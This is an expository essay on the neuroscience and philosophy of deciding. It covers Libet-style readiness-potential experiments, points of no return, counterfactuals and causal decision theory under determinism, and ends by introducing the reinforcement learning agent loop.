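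James also describes a robot with a few simple reflexes. It turns towards a target when it detects one, and backs away when it bumps into something. If its targets are usually in alcoves along the walls, it starts to follow the walls, as if it had worked out a strategy. Its designers never built in a rule for following walls or a system for making decisions. James doesn't deny that people make decisions in the everyday sense. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he says that the brain "produces behavior that is well described in that way", but needs no special process to do so.

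The argument about causation depends on treating decisions as non-physical. Many people who think everything is physical would say that a decision is a neural event, or a pattern of them, described in other terms. If the woman's decision on Wednesday night happened in her neurons, it could have helped cause Thursday's email.

James's claim about the brain is easier to test. If nothing in the brain corresponded to deciding, it would be hard to explain why the activity of the neurons Luo and colleagues recorded changed character at a particular time, just when clicks stopped influencing the rats' choices. The shift can't be the start of the movement, because it sometimes came a second earlier, and it isn't the start of planning either. Something in the rats' brains changed when they committed, whereas the robot has the same reflexes before and after it begins to follow a wall.

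The shift happened across regions that had also been accumulating evidence, and many of the same neurons took part in both phases, so it doesn't mean that the rats have a separate decider. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) found signs of evidence accumulation in most of the mouse brain, in small groups of neurons that drive movement preparation. James could accept both findings and describe commitment as a phase of action selection.

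If deciding is a kind of action selection, though, it would have to be a fairly abstract kind. LIP neurons represent a developing decision when it is tied to a particular eye movement. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, So and Shadlen (2022) recorded many such neurons in two monkeys that had to make extra eye movements before finishing a decision. These movements caused single neurons to stop representing the decision, but the neurons passed the information on to others that became active after the movement, so the monkeys could continue one decision across several actions.

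James replies that if an animal always has to respond after a stimulus, the data will seem to show sensing, then deciding, then acting, even if its brain doesn't normally work that way. Luo and colleagues' rats had to keep still until the clicks ended, so the task helped create the long gap between commitment and movement. When experimenters train animals to respond as soon as they decide, commitment and the start of movement occur close together.

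In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that deciding and acting are two modes of a single system, and still found a transition from deliberation to commitment. They recorded monkeys' neurons in three regions of the cortex and two parts of the globus pallidus, a structure that helps regulate movement. The transition was one of the four strongest patterns in the activity. Others tracked how the evidence turned into a choice and how the urge to decide grew with time.

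Nobody has yet shown that this kind of shift causes later evidence to stop affecting the choice. Rats do worse at the task when researchers inactivate some of the regions that Luo and colleagues recorded, so those regions are necessary for the task, but this doesn't establish what the shift does. Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain might trigger the shift, as one seems to in mice when a sound cues them to move. If researchers could trigger the shift early and the rats then ignored the remaining clicks, James would find it much harder to treat commitment as merely a description of the rats' behavior.

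Such an experiment would leave the woman's week largely unexplained, because Luo and colleagues limit their proposal to decisions that take between hundreds of milliseconds and a few seconds, and James sets aside tasks that need long reasoning. It also would not settle whether Mele is right that deciding is an action. A rat's neurons could look the same whether its commitment is an action or a brief event that happens to it, as Strawson thinks most human decisions are.

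## When is a spontaneous movement decided, and until when can it be stopped?

The rats in Luo and colleagues' experiment could base their decisions on clicks, but people also make movements for which they have no evidence to weigh, such as stretching or reaching for a cup. Benjamin Libet studied this kind of movement in the 1980s in his wrist-flexing experiment, the best-known experiment on the timing of human decisions. Mele tried a version of it. Libet concluded that people's brains had decided to move before the people themselves knew about it.

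### Libet's clock

Libet relied on a brain signal that Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965. In the last second or so before someone makes an unprompted movement, the voltage on the scalp above the brain's motor areas slowly becomes more negative. Kornhuber and Deecke called this the readiness potential and took it as a sign that the brain is planning and preparing the movement. The change is a few millionths of a volt, which is hard to make out in a single recording (Lavazza, 2016, *Free Will and Neuroscience*), so researchers line up many recordings by the moment the movement began and average them. The first published curve combined 512 movements.

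Libet's experiment went like this:

1. The participant watched a clock whose hand went round in under three seconds.
2. At a moment of her own choosing, and without planning it, she flexed her right wrist.
3. She then reported where the hand had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.
4. Meanwhile, Libet recorded when her muscle became active, and averaged the scalp recordings from the time before.

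On average, the readiness potential began 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Participants reported first feeling the urge to move only 200 milliseconds before muscle activity, though Libet thought the true figure was closer to 150. When participants had planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 1,000 milliseconds before muscle activity.

Libet concluded that the brain "decides" to start a spontaneous movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of deciding. He thought people could still veto the movement after becoming aware of the decision, but had only about a tenth of a second to do so. Lavazza objects that brain activity also precedes the choice to hold back, so the veto can't be a completely different kind of decision.

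People's reports of when they intended to move are unreliable. Lavazza describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the brain 200 milliseconds after a movement made people date their intention earlier. In another, people heard a sound between 5 and 60 milliseconds after pressing a button, and the longer the delay, the later they said they had intended to press. They can't simply have been reporting a time they had noted before they moved. But errors of this size probably can't explain the 350-millisecond gap between the start of the readiness potential and the reported intention, so it matters more what is happening when that potential begins.

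### What starts at 550 milliseconds?

In his chapter in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), Mele argues that Libet did not find early decisions. The first part of the readiness potential could accompany an urge to flex soon, a cause of such an urge, preparation for the movement, or merely imagining it. The person might form the intention to flex only later, perhaps when she becomes aware of wanting to move or even after that. If so, Libet has not shown that she decides unconsciously.

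Mele supports this with an experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller in which people decided, on hearing a tone, whether to tap a key. When they tapped, they did so 355 milliseconds after the tone on average, and in a second version their muscles became active after only about 150 milliseconds. They could not have moved so soon if a decision took 550 milliseconds to reach the muscles. The scalp signal before the tone was also the same whether or not they tapped. A defender of Libet could reply that a tone may trigger a movement by a faster route than an unprompted decision does, but would then need evidence for the slower route.

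Later studies predicted choices further in advance than Libet did. In 2008, Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, several seconds ahead, which of two buttons people would press, but they were right only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Mele thinks they may have found a slight unconscious leaning towards one button. In 2011, Fried and colleagues recorded from neurons directly and could predict a movement with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time people gave for their urge to move. They too may have detected something that makes a decision likely rather than the decision itself.

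### How averaging makes a ramp

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, say more precisely what the early signal might be. They suppose that activity in the brain's motor system is always drifting up and down at random, and that a person who has agreed to move at some point does so when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Their equation is close to the drift diffusion model, but with a leak:

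x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k × x(t)) × Δt + c × √Δt × ε

Here x is the activity and ε is a fresh random number, as before. I is a weak, constant push from knowing that one is supposed to move soon, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and c is the size of the noise. Schurger and colleagues set I at 0.11, k at 0.5, c at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.298. Without noise, x would level off at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, below the threshold, and the person would never move. She moves only when noise pushes x over the threshold.

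A simpler case shows where the readiness potential comes in. Suppose that every tenth of a second, a signal keeps nine tenths of its value and adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. The signal has no trend and isn't preparing for anything. Now we pick out every moment at which it stands at 2, and average what it was doing beforehand:

| Time before the signal stands at 2 | Average level |
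|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.08 |
| 2 seconds | 0.24 |
| 1 second | 0.70 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.18 |
| 0 seconds | 2.00 |

The average n steps earlier is 2 × 0.9ⁿ, a smooth ramp that gets steeper towards the end, much like an upside-down readiness potential. Part of the reason is that the signal carries over from one step to the next, so a high value usually follows other fairly high values. If each value were independent of the last, the average would stay at 0 until the final step. The other reason is that we average only the stretches that lead up to 2. The signal often climbs to 1.5 and sinks back, but we leave those climbs out unless the signal soon reaches 2. Libet selected in the same way, because his computer saved a recording only if the muscle became active.

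Nothing special happens two seconds before the signal reaches 2. If we knew only that the signal was at 0.24, we would expect it to fall slightly. Schurger's model uses the first crossing of a threshold, which changes the exact shape of the ramp but not the reason for it.

Schurger and colleagues chose the numbers in their model to fit how long people waited before moving in a version of Libet's task. The same numbers reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential in 14 people. They also tested a new prediction by sometimes playing a click that told people to press the button at once. If activity is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. In the 13 people tested, the scalp voltage in the half-second before the click was indeed more negative before fast responses than before slow ones. The click came at random, so people could not have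 been preparing for it, and Schurger and colleagues had left out the 4 per cent of trials in which people said the click caught them just as they were about to move.

On this account, the decision to move comes about 150 milliseconds before the button press, or 100 before the muscle becomes active. People in the experiment reported an urge 152 milliseconds before the press, so Libet's gap disappears. But Schurger and colleagues chose the figure of 150 beforehand, rather than deriving it from the model, because other signals from the motor system change at about that time. The model also fitted well with 200, and best with 100. They also grant that they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations. Brain signals become more alike from trial to trial before people act unprompted, and more so than before they act on a cue. The model can reproduce this only if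 the noise also shrinks as the movement approaches.

### Playing against a computer

If the readiness potential begins before the decision to move, people should still be able to keep still after the potential has begun. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015), using a game against a computer that monitored the players' brain signals. Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), gives the details.

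Twelve people took part, but two had readiness potentials too weak for the computer to use. Each player sat with a foot next to a pedal. After a light turned green, the player waited about two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time. Pressing while the light was green won points, and pressing after it turned red lost them. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train the computer to distinguish the 1.2 seconds before a movement from 1.2 seconds of rest. In the second and third stages, the computer turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Before the third stage, the researchers told the players that the computer was predicting their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

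| Outcome | Stage 1 (random) | Stage 2 (computer) | Stage 3 (players told) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Started to move but didn't press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Light turned red, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Knowing about the computer hardly helped the players. Whether they could stop depended on when the light turned red. If it turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active, players almost never moved, although their readiness potentials had begun more than a second before. If it turned red later, they started to move but could sometimes stop the foot before it pressed the pedal. There are therefore two points of no return, one for starting the movement and a later one for completing it.

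The trials without any movement are ambiguous, because the computer may have raised a false alarm. Schultze-Kraft looked for a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that has a different source from the readiness potential. A program trained to detect this weakening was right 58.9 per cent of the time in these trials, compared with 50.5 per cent, about chance level, when the red light had come at random. So players had probably been preparing to move in at least some of the trials without movement.

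This rules out the idea that the readiness potential sets off a chain of events that has to end in a movement. It is consistent with Libet, who allowed for a veto, and with Schurger's model. In that model, a player who stays still may not have cancelled anything, because her activity may have been rising towards the threshold without crossing it. The model therefore makes the difference between a cancelled movement and a false alarm less sharp than it looks.

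A point of no return 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active is compatible with Schurger's model, which places the decision only 100 milliseconds before. A player needs time to see the red light and react to it, so she may still be undecided when it comes on, and then decide and start moving before she can respond. The last moment when a light can stop her is therefore earlier than the last moment when her brain could still stop the movement.

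The figure is also an average. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, expect the point of no return to vary from trial to trial, and think it may be impossible to tell in a single trial when it has passed. They conclude that a car that braked as soon as it detected the driver's intention could save about 130 milliseconds, but the driver would lose the chance to change their mind.

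*Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (Ramawat, Marc and colleagues, 2024) looked for a point of no return in single trials by measuring finger force. Nineteen people held down a mouse button and lifted a finger at a go signal, unless a stop signal followed. About 42 times per person, the finger began to ease off and then pressed down again. In these trials the force stayed above a certain level, and whenever it fell below that level the button came up. The spring in the button may partly explain this, and the movements were responses to a signal, not spontaneous.

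People can stop a movement after the readiness potential begins, but they don't seem able to move without a readiness potential. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) showed 19 people a score for the size of their readiness potential after each of 300 movements and asked them to lower it, but found no evidence that they could. We would expect this from Schurger's model, in which a movement starts only when activity is high. But the signal's role is still disputed. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) treats it as a marker of inhibitory control, which people need to keep a commitment against their impulses.

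### Beeps instead of a clock

Libet's participants had to watch for an urge all the time and report it afterwards. In 2008, Matsuhashi and Hallett replaced Libet's clock with beeps at random times. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) explains and defends this method. The participant again moves a hand whenever she likes. If she hears a beep while intending to move, she cancels the movement. Otherwise she ignores the beep.

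The researchers then work out how long before each movement the ignored beeps came. Many come long before it, but there is a gap in ignored beeps starting about 1.5 seconds before the movement, because a participant who hears a beep at that stage notices her intention to move and cancels. Ignored beeps reappear just before the movement because she can no longer stop. Matsuhashi and Hallett put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

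The difference between 130 and 200 milliseconds may not mean much. One experiment used hands and sounds, and the other used feet and a light. People usually react faster to sounds than to lights, and signals from the brain take about 10 milliseconds longer to reach the leg than the hand. Schultze-Kraft also counted the red lights in steps of 100 milliseconds, so the 200 is approximate.

The two methods disagree far more about when the intention begins. Measured with beeps, it begins about 1.5 seconds before the movement, and measured with a clock, about 0.15 seconds before. An intention at 1.5 seconds would come well before Libet's readiness potential, which began 0.55 seconds before the movement, although in some experiments that signal starts as much as two seconds before. Verbaarschot and colleagues think this fits the view that an intention develops over time better than the view that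 it appears at one moment. A beep may also prompt people to notice a vague inclination that they wouldn't have reported with a clock. In their own experiment with 16 people, beeps made people move about 0.3 seconds sooner but did not alter the brain's preparation for the movement. The beep method also takes around 300 trials per person, so it can't date any single decision.

### Choices that matter

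People usually have no reason to flex a wrist at one moment instead of half a second later. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices like this with choices people had reasons for. Its 18 participants saw pairs of charities. In some trials, they pressed a key to choose which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed.

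People took 2.3 seconds on average over deliberate choices, which mattered, and 1 second over arbitrary ones, which didn't. Their choices agreed with ratings they had given earlier 91 per cent of the time when the choice was deliberate and 52 per cent when it was arbitrary. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones.

Maoz and colleagues call the readiness potential "strikingly absent" before deliberate choices, which overstates their evidence a little. Their first test of whether it was absent was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, favoured absence by about three to one. Analysed individually, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, and 5 still did before deliberate ones. The signal was certainly much weaker before deliberate choices, though. This is a problem for the view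 that it is a general sign of unconscious deciding, and also for the view that it simply reflects preparing to move a finger, since every trial ended with the same kind of key press. The difference fits Schurger's model well, because random fluctuations should matter most when reasons don't settle the choice.

The result makes it risky to generalise from wrist movements to decisions such as choosing a career, though it doesn't establish that people make deliberate choices consciously, or when they make them. Mele had warned against the same generalisation on other grounds. Libet told his participants not to think about what to do, so it is hardly surprising if conscious thought played little part just before they moved. The point of no return probably generalises better, since it seems to depend on how a movement starts and not on why the person makes it.

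Libet's participants had also agreed to flex a wrist before the clock started, so only the moment was left open. Tenenbaum's skydiver has likewise decided to jump but not exactly when. The woman with the job offer is in the same position on Thursday, with her acceptance written and her finger over "send". A researcher might find a readiness potential just before she presses it, but couldn't use it to date her decision to accept the job, which she made on Wednesday night.

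## If an agent had chosen otherwise, when would history have begun to differ?

On Thursday the woman with the job offer presses "send". To judge whether she chose well, a decision theorist compares what followed with what would have followed if she had declined. In causal decision theory, this means supposing that she declined and holding fixed everything she can't influence. She can't influence the past or the laws of nature, so both should stay the same.

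Suppose an agent presses "send" in a world with deterministic laws. Those laws, together with the complete state of the world at one time, settle its state at every other time. The laws and the state of the world a thousand years ago therefore imply that she presses "send". If she hadn't pressed it, either that earlier state would have been different or something would have broken the laws. *Decision-making under determinism*, which sets out this problem, notes that several facts can each be outside someone's control and still logically settle what she does.

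The theorist also has to say when the supposed history departs from the real one. In the version of Newcomb's problem with the overnight predictor, the contents of the box stay the same if history departs on Thursday, but they may differ if it departs before the agent forms her intention on Wednesday night.

### A small miracle

David Lewis's answer was that history would have departed shortly before the act, through a small breach of the laws. On his theory, "if she had declined, she would have kept her old job" is true if she keeps it in the most similar possible world in which she declines. Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong result for "if Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". A world in which Nixon pushes the button and the mechanism fails seems much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Lewis replied that only certain similarities count. In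 order of importance, the most similar world:

1. avoids large, widespread violations of our laws;
2. matches our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoids small, local violations.

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga (2001) applies these criteria to Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. A world where she doesn't crack it and no laws are violated differs from ours at every moment, so it does badly on the second criterion. A world where a few extra neurons fire in her brain just before 8:00, leading her to put the egg back in the fridge, does better. It contains one small "miracle", Lewis's term for a violation of the laws, and matches ours at all earlier times.

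A miracle just after 8:00 might instead preserve the whole future, but Lewis thought it would have to be enormous. By 8:05 there is a cooked egg in the pan, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour may have filmed her. If she had never cracked it, the miracle would have to fake all these traces. Lewis therefore didn't need to stipulate that the past stays fixed. He expected this to follow from the fact that events leave many traces afterwards and few beforehand.

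Elga shows that the later miracle can be tiny too. Suppose the laws are Newton's, which work equally well in both directions of time. If someone reversed the velocity of every particle at 8:05, the egg would uncook and jump back into its shell. For this to happen, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would have to converge on the egg at exactly the right moment. Moving a few molecules in the pan would prevent this. They would hit their neighbours differently, the disturbance would spread, and the egg would sit there and cool.

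If we move the same few molecules in the real state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards, the egg doesn't return to its shell, for the same reason. Going back in time, it sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots. Forwards in time, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, gradually became fresher and warmed up, and by 8:05 looked exactly like an egg that Gretta had just cooked. In this history, her memory and the neighbour's film are false, and arose through similar coincidences.

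A world without Gretta's act can match ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards with only one small miracle. The world in which she puts the egg back is no closer to ours by Lewis's criteria, so they don't support the obvious claim that, without her act, there would have been no cooked egg. The same problem arises for many everyday processes that don't run backwards, such as milk mixing into coffee.

### Keeping the visible world fixed

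The absurd egg history obeys Newton's laws until the miracle, but it is extremely improbable. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer therefore add probabilities to the laws. Their approach relies on statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles. A microstate specifies the exact condition of every particle, while a macrostate specifies only coarse features, such as the temperature and density in each small region. Entropy measures how many microstates fit a given macrostate, which is usually a vast number. Similarly, only one arrangement of 100 coins is all heads, but about 10²⁹ arrangements are half heads.

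Ludwig Boltzmann explained the melting of ice by observing that nearly all the microstates compatible with an ice cube in warm water lead to higher entropy, and so to melted ice. But since the laws work in both directions, nearly all of them also lead back to higher entropy in the past. This would make it almost certain that the cube had formed by itself out of lukewarm water. Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, follows Albert in adding two claims to the dynamical laws:

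- The Past Hypothesis: the universe began in a certain macrostate of very low entropy.
- A probability distribution: all the microstates compatible with that beginning are equally likely, in the sense that probability is spread evenly over them.

Together, these make it overwhelmingly likely that the ice cube was once larger. They also let people treat a footprint as a record of someone walking by. According to Loewer, several futures have a substantial probability given the world's present macrostate, but far fewer pasts do, because the macrostate contains so many records.

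Loewer then gives an exact condition for statements about decisions. "If I were to decide D at time t, the probability of B would be x" is true if and only if:

P(B | M(t) & D(t)) = x

M(t) is the macrostate of the whole world at t, including the agent's brain, and the probabilities take the laws and the Past Hypothesis as given. Loewer assumes that a decision is a localised brain event or state that is smaller than anything macroscopic, has a non-zero probability, and is correlated with bodily movements. The decisions open to an agent are those compatible with the macrostate of her brain. Loewer treats them as equally likely for simplicity, though he says they certainly are not.

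Loewer keeps the laws and the present macrostate fixed and lets the microstate vary, so a different decision requires no miracle. If the woman had decided on Thursday not to press "send", her desk, her inbox and nearly all of recorded history would have been the same at that moment. But under deterministic laws, a different microstate on Thursday requires a different microstate at every earlier time. History would therefore have begun to differ at the beginning of the universe, although the difference would not have been visible until Thursday.

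Loewer argues that even if the remote past would have been different had an agent moved a finger, she does not control it. Control requires a correlation between deciding that something be so and its being so, and the agent must know of that correlation, but nobody knows which ancient particles would have been elsewhere. If Atlantis existed but left no traces, the probability that it existed, given the present macrostate, is tiny. Loewer's account therefore implies that if the agent had lifted her other hand, there would probably have been no Atlantis. He finds this strange but harmless, since the probability is equally tiny whatever she decides.

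The physical assumption about decisions is more doubtful. Luo and colleagues detected commitment in rats from the combined activity of hundreds of neurons, and an event of that size may already be too large for Loewer's purposes. He could say that something smaller determined the choice earlier, but then what he calls a decision might be a stray fluctuation that the woman would not recognise as making up her mind.

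In *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, Frisch (2005) doubts that the approach explains why acts affect only the future. The explanation depends on small differences growing into large ones, and many systems do the opposite. When someone removes a partition in a box, the gas behind it spreads in the same way for almost every microstate. Flipping a light switch may also leave no lasting macroscopic difference, because the walls absorb the light. Yet people think the switch turned on the light, just as they think a butterfly's wings could cause a storm. Loewer can partially answer this, because he needs small differences to grow mainly between brain and hand, and brains do turn small differences into movements. The finger's movement then turns on the light, even if no visible trace remains a day later.

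Frisch's other main objection concerns acts and events large enough to be part of the macrostate. Suppose that a billiard ball now lies in a pocket. Given this macrostate, the ball almost certainly rolled in a second ago, and the cue ball almost certainly struck it just before. But if we suppose that the ball didn't roll in, it may no longer be likely that the cue ball struck it. With invented numbers, if the probability that the ball didn't roll in is 10⁻¹², and the probability that it neither rolled in nor was struck is 0.9 × 10⁻¹², then supposing that it didn't roll in makes it 90 per cent likely that it wasn't struck. The earlier event would then depend on the later one.

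Loewer avoids this by tracing every such supposition back to an earlier time when a decision, or something equally small, could have gone differently. For Nixon, this is the last time he could have decided to push the button and acted at once. Frisch asks why the account should be based on tiny decisions rather than ordinary actions, and concludes that it works at best for microscopic changes in systems that amplify them.

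### How far back does history branch?

Loewer looks for the last moment at which things could have gone differently. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, thinks this can make the imagined history too strange. Suppose your friend Clare met you at a café, and you ask what would have happened if she hadn't. You imagine that some mishap delayed her and that she would have sent a message to explain, rather than that she walked up to the door and inexplicably swerved away.

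Fernandes therefore rewinds history to a "branchpoint", the time at or before the event in question when the probability that it would happen was closest to one half. If several times tie, the latest one counts. Under deterministic laws, the probabilities are conditional on the full macroscopic history up to that point. The theorist then asks how likely the consequence is, given that history and the supposed event. If nine in ten of the ways for Clare to miss the meeting from there involve a mishap, then if she had missed it, there would have been a 0.9 probability of a mishap.

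In the job offer example, the two proposals can have history branch on different days. Suppose the woman was as likely to accept as to decline on Wednesday evening, but 95 per cent likely to accept by Thursday morning. Loewer asks what would have happened if she had decided otherwise at the last moment. On Fernandes's proposal, history branches on Wednesday evening, so if she hadn't sent the email, she would probably never have made up her mind to take the job.

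This is a sensible way to reason about evidence, but it would be a poor way to choose. If a colleague learned on Friday that there had been no email, he would be right to infer that she had never settled on leaving. But suppose that, in the version of Newcomb's problem with the overnight predictor, the woman intends to take one box. If history branches before she forms that intention, the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty had she taken both. A causal theorist who relied on this counterfactual would end up recommending one box.

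Fernandes wouldn't use the proposal in this way, because she thinks no single method can serve both purposes. Her example is someone who decides to swat if and only if there is a fly in front of him. If he hadn't decided to swat, there would have been no fly. That is true as a matter of evidence, but he can't get rid of a fly by deciding not to swat it. For control, she prefers to ask whether a decision raises the probability of an outcome given what the agent knows while deliberating, including his own beliefs and desires. Her test resembles Eells's reply to Newcomb's problem, and it also depends on how well people know their own motives.

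Fernandes also leaves open the outcomes of chance events after the branchpoint. If you decline to bet on a coin that then lands heads, she would say only that you would have had an even chance of winning if you had bet on heads, since nothing had settled the toss when you were deberating, though it is natural to say that you would have won. Her view fits the decision analysts' distinction between a good decision and a good outcome.

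### What makes a physical system an agent?

In Loewer's account, a decision is open only relative to a description that leaves out the brain's microstate. The physicist Carlo Rovelli builds this kind of omission into the definition of an agent. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he defines an agent as a system whose physical links to what came before we ignore in a given description. In this wide sense, a meteorite is an agent to someone who studies its impact on the Moon's surface but not where it came from.

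People are agents in a narrower sense. Rovelli calls a system an "independent agent" if its own internal workings govern what it does and are too complex for us to reconstruct. If we could reconstruct them, as with a computer that controls a door, he would call it an "internal agent" instead. So the woman might be an independent agent to a stranger but closer to an internal agent to the friend who knew on Monday that she would accept.

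Rovelli describes a choice among N alternatives as N possible macroscopic histories that are identical until the choice begins and differ after it ends. When one of them happens, an observer gains log₂ N bits of information, or three bits for a choice among eight options. He asks where this information comes from, and why the histories branch towards the future when the laws of particles have no preferred direction in time.

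His answer is a simple model. A warm system, the agent, occasionally touches a cooler one, the world, which consists of N parts at the same temperature. At each contact, a little heat usually passes from the agent to one of the parts. For a while that part is warmer than the rest, so the contact has picked out one of N alternatives and left a visible mark. If the heat is Q and the temperatures are T_a for the agent and T_w for the world, entropy rises by about:

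ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a

Rovelli argues that the information a choice creates can't exceed the accompanying increase in entropy. Each bit requires an increase of at least 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. If the agent is at 310 kelvin and the world at 300, it must give off at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat to choose between two options. This is far too little to limit what people can choose, but if the temperatures are equal, no amount of heat is enough. A world at the same temperature everywhere would have no agents or memories.

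The model uses the flow of heat from warm to cold to explain why choosing has a direction in time. It also treats choosing as a process with a beginning and an end, during which entropy rises. But it includes nothing like deliberation, so a hot stone that rolls against one of several cold ones would fit it equally well. Rovelli acknowledges that people choose because of values, memories and calculations. He says that where these fully determine the choice, as rules determine a chess computer's move, the choice itself produces no entropy. His account of information therefore applies less to a choice the more completely the person's reasons explain it.

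### Betting on the laws of nature

Usually it makes no practical difference whether a supposed act changes the past or breaks the laws, because nobody's salary depends on the exact laws of physics. Arif Ahmed devised bets for which it does. Suppose that an agent is 95 per cent confident in a deterministic theory D. She can bet on D by raising her hand, or against it by keeping her hand down:

| | D is true | D is false |
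|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $100 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $0 | $100 |

She should surely raise her hand. But suppose she uses Lewis's small miracles and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down. If D is true and she is going to keep her hand down, then raising it would require a breach of D, so D would have been false. So if she were to raise her hand, D would be true only if it is actually true and she was going to raise her hand anyway. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so raising her hand is worth $47.50. By the same reasoning, keeping it down loses only if D is true and she was going to keep it down anyway, so it is worth $52.50.

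Becoming more certain of what she will do doesn't help. If her probability of raising her hand is p, raising it is worth 95p dollars and keeping it down is worth 95p + 5. She should bet against D even if she is 99.9 per cent confident in it, though the advantage shrinks to ten cents. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame this result on the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, not on causal decision theory itself.

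She could keep the laws fixed and let the past vary instead. Then D is 95 per cent likely whatever she does, and she rightly raises her hand. But now someone offers her a bet on the past. Let H be the claim that the world's initial state was one that, according to D, leads to her raising her hand today:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

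This is Newcomb's problem with the early universe in place of the predictor. She can't affect H, so a causal theorist should keep her hand down and take the extra $1,000. But if she keeps the laws fixed, she must conclude that H would be true whenever D is if she raised her hand, and false if she kept it down. Raising her hand then looks better by about $949,000.

The bet also creates a problem for Loewer's reply about the remote past. He said nobody controls ancient particles, because nobody knows of a suitable correlation between them and a decision. But the agent is nearly sure that H is true if and only if she raises her hand, so by his test she seems to control whether H is true.

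Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's theory. Let R(X) be the probability of X supposing that she raises her hand, and K(X) its probability supposing that she keeps it down. Betting on D is better only if R(D) is greater than K(not D). If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so R(H) is at least R(D). If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false, so K(not D) is at least K(H). Putting these together:

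R(H) ≥ R(D) > K(not D) ≥ K(H)

So whenever she should bet on D, raising her hand also makes H more probable. If the prize for H is large enough, she will then raise her hand in the bet on the past too. No method of supposing acts can support both betting on D and always taking the extra money.

James Joyce replies that if D is true, the agent doesn't really face a decision, since one of her options is impossible, though she doesn't know which. She can therefore ignore the cases in which D is true. This works for the bet on the past, where keeping her hand down is better by $1,000. But in the bet on D, it leaves only the cases in which betting against D wins.

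Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that Elga's proof assumes the agent has the same credences in both bets. But as in Death in Damascus, an agent's credences can change while she deliberates. When the prize is for D, she leans towards raising her hand and becomes confident that H is true. When the prize is for H, she leans towards keeping it down and becomes confident that H is false. By the time she acts, she has different credences in the two bets, so the proof doesn't rule out her choosing correctly in both.

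If she faces both bets at once, with one hand to raise, she has a new problem with combined payoffs. Keeping her hand down then pays $900 more than raising it if D is true, and $1,100 more if D is false. She can sensibly give up a likely $100 for a certain $1,000, even though this means betting against a theory she believes.

Fusco leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks the agent can decide what to do without settling this. That seems too optimistic even for the bet on D by itself. With Lewis's miracles, keeping her hand down is better by $5 whatever the value of p, so no shift in the agent's leanings will make her bet on D. She also has to hold the laws fixed when she considers that bet, and the past fixed when she considers the bet on H. Fusco explains how the agent's credences could differ between the bets, but not why she should also hold different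 things fixed.

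## What changes when the world does not wait for an agent to think?

Someone betting on the laws of nature can think for as long as she likes, because the bets stay the same in the meantime. In many other choices, the options change while a person thinks. A driver who wants to change lanes, for example, may find that the gap has closed by the time she decides. Computer scientists who build artificial agents have had to deal with this problem, because in their standard model the world doesn't change while the agent thinks.

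### The loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It goes round the same loop again and again:

1. It observes the state of its environment.
2. It computes an action.
3. The environment changes, partly because of that action.
4. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, and observes the new state.

The environment is everything outside the agent, and researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to the new state s′. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The aim of training is to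 find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

Combining the two gives the probability that the state changes from s to s′:

P(s′ | s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

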